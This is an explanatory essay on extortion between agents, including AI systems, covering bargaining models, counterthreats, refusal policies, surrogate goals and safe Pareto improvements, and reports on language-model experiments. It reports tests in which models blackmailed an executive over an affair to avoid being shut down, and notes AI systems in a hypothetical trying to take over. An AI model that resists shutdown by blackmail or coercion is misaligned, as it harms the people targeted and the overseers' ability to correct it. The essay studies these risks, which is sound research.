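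A target's particular worries matter too. *An investigation of individual willingness to pay ransomware* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found a strong link between how much people worried about a data breach and how much ransom they would pay. Someone with a good backup doesn't need a decryption key, but may still pay to keep private files from being published. A gang that learns this can threaten to publish the files instead of threatening to withhold them.

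### AI models that find leverage

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 language models from several developers in simulated companies. In one test, a model had access to company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did this in 96% of runs.

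Nobody had told the models to blackmail the executive. They had to work out what he would hate to have happen and connect it with a demand. The test therefore shows that language models can recognise leverage and may use it without being asked.

It is much weaker evidence of how the models choose between possible threats. The researchers had put the affair in the emails and left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. A test of choice would need several secrets or harms that were equally easy to use, only some of which mattered to the executive. The researchers also did not measure how much the models minded hurting him. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed him anyway, so a model's stated disapproval may be a poor guide to its α.

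*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes coercion and extortion among the conflicts that advanced AI could make worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that better ways for AI systems to make commitments could help them cooperate but could also make their threats more credible. The report surveys possible risks and doesn't estimate how often AI systems would extort each other.

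No published experiment seems to have varied how much the threatener shares the target's concern while keeping everything else the same. The bargaining tests by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues come closest to using suffering as the threatened harm, because some of the threats are to hurt a person. But those tests examine how the target responds, so they don't show whether indifference makes a threatener more likely to extort.

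An experiment could test this by giving one AI agent a budget and the ability to destroy things that a second agent values. The researchers would deduct a share α of the second agent's loss from the first agent's score, and raise α from 0 to 1 in small steps. If destroying a dollar's worth of value cost the first agent five cents, Nash's model predicts that the payment would shrink steadily and reach zero at α = 0.95. Schelling's account predicts that an agent able to commit to its price could keep demanding nearly everything. If threats were equally common at every α, the difference in values would not be causing them in that setting.

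## Can the difference in values be narrowed or made harmless?

If indifference to suffering helps threateners, one remedy is to spread concern about suffering until no powerful agent is indifferent to it. Other remedies leave the difference in values in place but make it less useful to threateners. Targets could hide what they care about, punish threats or refuse to pay. They could also try to ensure that carrying out a threat harms nothing important.

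### Changing values or hiding them

In Nash's model, Bob's payment to Alice would fall from $4,750 to $2,250 if he could persuade her to care half as much about the animals as he does. But he would probably find it easier to persuade someone like Carol, who would never have threatened anybody. If Carol came to care as much as Bob, Alice could do $10,000 of harm to each of them for the same $500, and the threat ratio *t* would rise from 20 to 40. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that converting Carol could therefore attract threats, unless she helps Bob resist or punish Alice. If nine out of ten powerful agents learn to care about animals, the tenth can threaten all nine.

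Bob could also narrow the gap by caring less. Baumann mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off an agent's utility function at a certain level, which would limit the size of threats. But if Bob's concern stopped growing at 200 animals, Alice could still threaten that many. He would also no longer spend more to rescue 4,000 animals than to rescue 200, even when nobody was threatening him.

Alice can't exploit a concern she doesn't know about, so Bob might hide it. But then he couldn't pay an honest farmer to give 200 hens more room. In Nash's model, he gains as much from that deal as he would lose to an extortionist, so complete secrecy benefits him only if he expects to meet more extortionists than honest farmers. He would also have to stop giving openly to animal charities.

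Bob could pay less by understating his concern. If he convinced everyone that he valued the hens' welfare at $1,000, an extortionist would get only $250 from him, and the farmer would accept $750 for the larger cages instead of $5,250. But to make the threat unprofitable, he would have to claim a value below the $500 it costs to carry out. The larger cages also cost the farmer $500, so that claim would prevent the trade too. The extortionist and the farmer would be slow to believe him anyway, since every buyer has a reason to understate what he would pay.

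Bob could instead keep fewer things that Alice wants. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets should accumulate things that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, rather than money. Bob could also spend his $10,000 on animals now, though he would then have nothing left for an emergency or a better opportunity.

### Punishment and counterthreats

*Factors of extortion scenarios* uses Bob's second button to show how retaliation could deter Alice. If he is certain to press it once she has pressed hers, it destroys another $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his own, so carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and leaves him $11,000 worse off. (Baumann allows Bob to go into debt.) The table compares the original threat with this one:

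| | Without the counterthreat | With the counterthreat |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ for a demand of $1,000 | 2 | 0.4 |
| *r*₂ for a demand of $1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| *t* | 20 | 4.4 |
| Chance of payment Alice needs for that demand | 33% | 71% |
| Payment in Nash's model | $4,750 | $4,250 |

Here *t* counts retaliation as part of the execution cost, unlike in Baumann's Cold War example, and this cuts *t* by more than three-quarters. But Alice can respond by demanding more. Any demand between $2,500 and $5,500 still meets all three of Baumann's conditions, so the counterthreat protects Bob much better against small demands than against large ones. In Nash's model, the counterthreat lowers the payment by only $500, half the difference between what retaliation costs Alice and what it costs Bob. A punishment that costs Bob nothing lowers it more. If the police took $2,000 from Alice whenever she carried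 out a threat, the payment would fall to $3,750.

If Alice presses her button anyway, she and Bob lose a total of $13,500 instead of $10,500. Bob has the same commitment problem as Alice, because once she has pressed her button, pressing his would gain him nothing and cost him another $1,000. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. He also warns that preparing counterthreats may look like preparing threats, and that being ready to use counterthreats can make a conflict worse.

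Bob might punish Alice for making a threat even if she backs down, which would also deter her from bluffing. But if he paid her and then punished her, she would have less reason to leave the animals alone next time.

None of this deters an agent with nothing to lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests keeping future agents vulnerable or risk-averse enough to care about being punished. An AI system wouldn't care enough if it held no assets, didn't mind being switched off and never needed to trade with anyone.

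Alliances spread the burden of punishing threateners. Baumann argues that most agents should favour such measures as long as they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets, because extortion destroys value on average. But each would rather leave enforcement to others. The most vulnerable agents have the strongest reason to contribute, while an agent indifferent to suffering has little reason to help prevent threats of suffering. It might still support a general law against extortion, since somebody could threaten its money or factories.

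### Refusing to pay

Alice profits from demanding $1,000 only if the chance that Bob pays is greater than one in three, so Bob could commit to never paying, or to paying slightly less than a third of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar policy for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers a way to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains his rule with $10. If an even split is fair and the first player proposes to keep $6, the second should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would bring, and so has no reason to make the unfair one. Because the second player still usually accepts, both will probably get some money even if the first made an unfair offer by honest mistake.

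Bob has to refuse much more often when facing extortion than in the trade over cages. In the trade, Alice is entitled to some share of the gain, so Bob only has to stop her from profiting by asking for more than that share. A fair payment for not hurting animals is zero, so with extortion he has to remove her entire expected profit. The table assumes that Alice demands $1,000 and always carries out her threat if he refuses.

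| Bob's policy | Alice's average profit | Bob's average loss if she threatens him anyway | Animals mistreated on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| Pay one time in three | $0 | $7,000 | 133 |
| Pay one time in five | −$200 | $8,200 | 160 |
| Never pay | −$500 | $10,000 | 200 |

If each threat were an isolated event, never paying would leave Bob better off than always paying only if it prevented more than 90% of threats. To do better than always paying, a policy of paying just under a third of the time would have to prevent about 86% of them. The case for refusing is stronger if every payment attracts more extortionists, as Bob fears, and weaker if most threateners are spiteful, badly informed or already committed, and so won't be deterred.

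To choose the right odds, Bob has to know what carrying out the threat would cost Alice. If she could hurt all 200 animals for $50, she would make an average profit of $300 from a target who paid a third of the time, and Bob would have to pay less than 5% of the time to deter her. If it cost her $1, he could pay only about once in a thousand times. So when a threatener is indifferent to suffering and can cause it very cheaply, paying rarely enough to deter her is almost the same as never paying. Bob also needs to commit to the odds in advance, because once Alice has made a credible threat, he would rather pay the $1,000 every time.

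Under another rule, whether to give in depends on why the threatener is so determined. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers agents that follow logical decision theory, which roughly means they consider how others would respond to the way they make decisions. They would swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but not a driver who had made himself as unyielding as a boulder because he expected them to swerve. They would also pay rent to a landlord who evicts people who don't pay so that he can let the flat to somebody else, rather than to frighten tenants into paying.

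Under this rule, Bob would refuse Alice if she had signed a contract with Carol to make her threat believable. He would also refuse an unyielding agent she had hired to deliver the demand. But he might pay someone who would hurt the animals for reasons unrelated to him. Bob would have difficulty telling these cases apart. For example, an AI developer could train a system to be stubborn and then claim the stubbornness was accidental. And if Alice had committed herself to the threat before she learned of Bob's rule, she would still hurt the animals when he refused.

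### Surrogate goals

All the policies so far try to prevent threats or payments. Oesterheld's surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal for threats to target, instead changes what happens when someone carries out a threat.

Baumann gives the example of an agent who wants money but cares more about staying alive. To avoid death threats, she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

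Suppose an AI system manages Bob's money and treats Alice burning $500 of her own money as just as bad as her mistreating 200 animals. In the earlier case where Alice didn't know how much Bob minded, she demanded $4,750, he refused 47.5% of the time, and she mistreated an average of 95 animals. If the system bargains as Bob would have, Alice makes the same demand and is refused just as often, but she responds to refusals by burning money, so no animals suffer. Bob's average loss falls from $3,622 to $2,494, all of it in payments.

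In this example, the surrogate goal therefore removes all the suffering from executed threats but less than a third of Bob's loss. Baumann acknowledges that it doesn't stop extortionists from getting richer, and suggests combining it with other measures. Unlike a policy of never paying, the surrogate goal gives Alice no reason to object, because she earns the same amount as before.

### What a surrogate goal has to satisfy

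One of Baumann's requirements is that a surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's other goals when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of exactly that size almost never occur, so the agent can normally ignore them. A more elegant version makes the agent mind a sphere only if somebody creates it as part of a threat. The agent then needs a reliable way to recognise threats, and it may struggle to distinguish them from offers to trade.

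The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to what the agent originally cared about. If the woman in Baumann's example chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, an extortionist could threaten both goals with one death threat. Baumann also prefers a goal with no upper limit, such as minding larger spheres more. An extortionist who wants to put more pressure on her can then threaten to build a bigger sphere, whereas he might add a death threat if she minded only whether a sphere existed. Burning money has this property too, since Alice can always threaten to burn more.

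Threateners also have to believe that the agent has changed. If they don't, they will threaten the original goal. This leaves the agent no worse off than if it had never adopted a surrogate, provided it responds to those threats as it did before. But once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to keep that secret, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers of AI systems might avoid the problem by including the surrogate goal from the start and letting outsiders inspect the system.

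Baumann later pointed out that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with keeping it from interfering with the agent's other goals. If an agent spends nothing on the surrogate goal, threateners who watch its behaviour have little reason to believe it has that goal. Spending something on the goal could persuade them, but would waste resources.

The surrogate goal should also make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it. They would have to do this before the change took effect, so the punishment would fall on what the agent originally cared about. If it made threats more attractive, it would encourage extortion. The right balance can also change, for instance if new mining technology makes platinum cheap.

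In practice, the agent may have to favour the threatener slightly because it doesn't know her costs. Suppose Bob's system thinks Alice might be able to hurt the animals for as little as $400. To make sure she prefers to burn money, it has to treat burning just under $400 as being as bad as hurting the animals. If hurting them would have cost her $500, her payment in Nash's model rises from $4,750 to about $4,800. Bob gives up only about $50, since carrying out the threat was already cheap compared with the harm. He would give up more if he knew less about her costs.

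### Stability, jokers and other people

An agent with a surrogate goal, such as caring about platinum spheres, may want to drop the goal so that nobody can use it to threaten the agent, or protect the goal by adopting another surrogate. Arbital's article on hyperexistential risk raised a version of this problem when it rejected the decoy. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its values as they are. An agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its values, because it chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it. It would take threats against the sphere seriously if that was part of the policy. Baumann doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, but he admits that it isn't clear how to build such a commitment.

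Someone might also attack the surrogate for fun. If a joker burns $500, Bob loses nothing, but a system that treats this as a $10,000 loss might spend nearly that much to stop him. If the surrogate were something easy, such as stacking boxes in a certain pattern, it could attract a lot of jokers. An expensive surrogate discourages them, and a dormant one lets the system ignore anybody who makes no demand. A joker who does make a demand is harder to ignore, but he is then an extortionist, who could have threatened the animals if there were no surrogate.

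Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people care about the same victims. Suppose ten people love the same 200 animals and each adopts a different surrogate. A threat against the animals still puts pressure on all ten, while a threat against one surrogate puts pressure on only one person, so Alice may go back to threatening the animals. The ten could agree on a single surrogate, but people whose values only partly overlap might not want to share one, because each could end up paying to stop threats aimed at the others. Baumann would ideally map original goals to surrogates in a way that preserves how similar the goals are to each other, but he doesn't know how a large group would agree on such a mapping.

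Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which carrying out the threat would do good. Bob's system could act as though donations to an animal charity were terrible, so that Alice would respond to a refusal by giving the charity $500. Unless this goal stayed dormant, however, the system would also try to prevent ordinary donations. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

### Tests on language models

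Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat exactly like a real one, using 101 scenarios that each had a version with either threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement in its directory. If he refuses, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant or, in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount of its own money.

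They compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, so that the model gave in equally often to real and surrogate threats. The other two used three separate requests, in which the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as a real one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. One of these two also used fine-tuning to improve the rewriting.

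A model that knows the threat is harmless might take it less seriously, and Alice would then go back to threatening the animals. Separating the requests addresses this weakness. Fine-tuning and the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both produced responses much closer to those given to real threats than instructions alone did.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anybody making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed behaviour by about 9%, and instructions alone changed it by more than 10% when the models answered without reasoning first. Instructions alone also made one model, Claude 3 Opus, much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions.

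Some models needed adjusting before the experiment could work. In early trials, a few seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed the instructions to reduce both problems. An AI system that pays to prevent pointless threats from being carried out would attract harmless threats even without a surrogate goal, but it would soon run out of money.

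The results have clear limits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, in April 2024. It refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse. Nobody was choosing what to threaten, so the tests did not measure whether real threateners would believe in a surrogate goal or target it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each type of threat, which would come closer to answering that question.

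### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the agents would otherwise have dealt with each other, so they don't have to agree on who would have won or what outcome would be fair.

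*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers each decide whether to dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. She would never choose to concede, because swerving always leaves her better off. Before they play, the drivers agree to write their moves on pieces of paper and let the results determine what they actually do. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

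| Moves | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver's paper reads "dare" and the second's reads "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. If both papers read "dare", a random device makes them crash 5 times in 12 and both swerve otherwise.

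Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5. Rescaling an agent's utilities this way doesn't change its choices, so both drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Each driver therefore does at least as well in the new game, whatever they both write, even if each is sure the other would have swerved.

Promises like these need enforcement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards from what the players did. One kind is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. Alice wouldn't normally give up her ability to hurt animals for nothing, since it earns her money. But she might promise to burn money whenever she would have hurt them, as long as Bob promised to take the new threat as seriously as the old one.

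Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 moves per player to find out how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Letting the players pay each other made these improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. Random payoffs don't resemble extortion, however, so we can't infer from the experiment how often threateners and targets could make such a deal.

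Under one proposal, Alice would sell an outside investor the right to receive the $500 if Bob refuses, instead of burning it. The investor would pay in advance. If Bob refuses 47.5% of the time, that right is worth $237.50, which Alice and Bob could share. The proposal requires that the investor can't influence the bargaining, that the players don't commit themselves to particular moves before the sale, and that the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. Otherwise Alice could raise the price by making a refusal more likely.

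### Who would agree to them?

Agents might not use a safe Pareto improvement even if it would help them all. An agent that expects conflict to do less harm has less reason to avoid it and may demand more. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If Bob's system refused more demands because Alice would only burn money, she would stop cooperating. The Center is studying two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part in the improvement. The second, which is stricter in some ways, is that they don't depend on whether the agent expected the other side to take part.

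The stricter condition could be hard to meet. If Bob knows that his AI system will have a surrogate goal in twenty years, he may take risks today he would otherwise avoid. For a similar reason, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it decides how hard to bargain still stands to lose something it cares about.

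*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes agents that bargain through computer programs that can "renegotiate" when talks would end in conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one AI system demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values and another demands 80%. The demands are incompatible, and by default the second system would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, the systems make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then try to take over without the device. Both prefer this outcome to the original one, though it is still bad.

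The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this nearly certain, because the systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might adopt a sensible-sounding rule that a system can't change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everybody, that rule would prevent a system from adopting a surrogate goal, because nobody could approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to ask people. The exception would need careful wording, since a system could otherwise change its values for another reason and call the change a surrogate goal.

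Work on these problems is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February, published its agenda in April, and later reported initial tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). It is also building a benchmark for reasoning about these improvements, but says that very limited capacity is holding the work back. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) roughly describes which behaviour such tests should count as unambiguously bad. According to the agenda, current models have mostly been poor at thinking about the subject, even with a lot of background material. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is some reason to doubt that AI systems will work out the right approach before they need it.

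### Does discussing threats make them more likely?

People hesitate to circulate research on threats of mass suffering partly because they worry it could give a future AI system the idea of making such threats.

People who favour open discussion reply that a superintelligent system would hardly need it to think of extortion. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments routinely threaten to hurt people's families. Supporters also think a small, closed group is unlikely to solve such a complicated problem.

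This is a good argument against keeping the general idea secret. It is weaker for details that aren't obvious, such as which organisations would pay the most to prevent suffering, or how a threatener could make a commitment that nobody can undo. A superintelligent system might work these out, but a person or a less capable system might not, and either could act before a superintelligent system does.

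The remedies need different amounts of publicity. Hiding values works only if Bob keeps quiet. A policy of refusing to give in deters only threateners who know about it, and a surrogate goal fails if nobody knows about it. Researchers could therefore publish their work on defences while withholding lists of vulnerable targets, although it is hard to explain a defence without describing the threat it counters.

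The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering asking AI companies to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in their training data. Researchers could test the worry by training two copies of a model, one with that material and one without, and comparing how often each makes threats and how well each keeps threats from being carried out.
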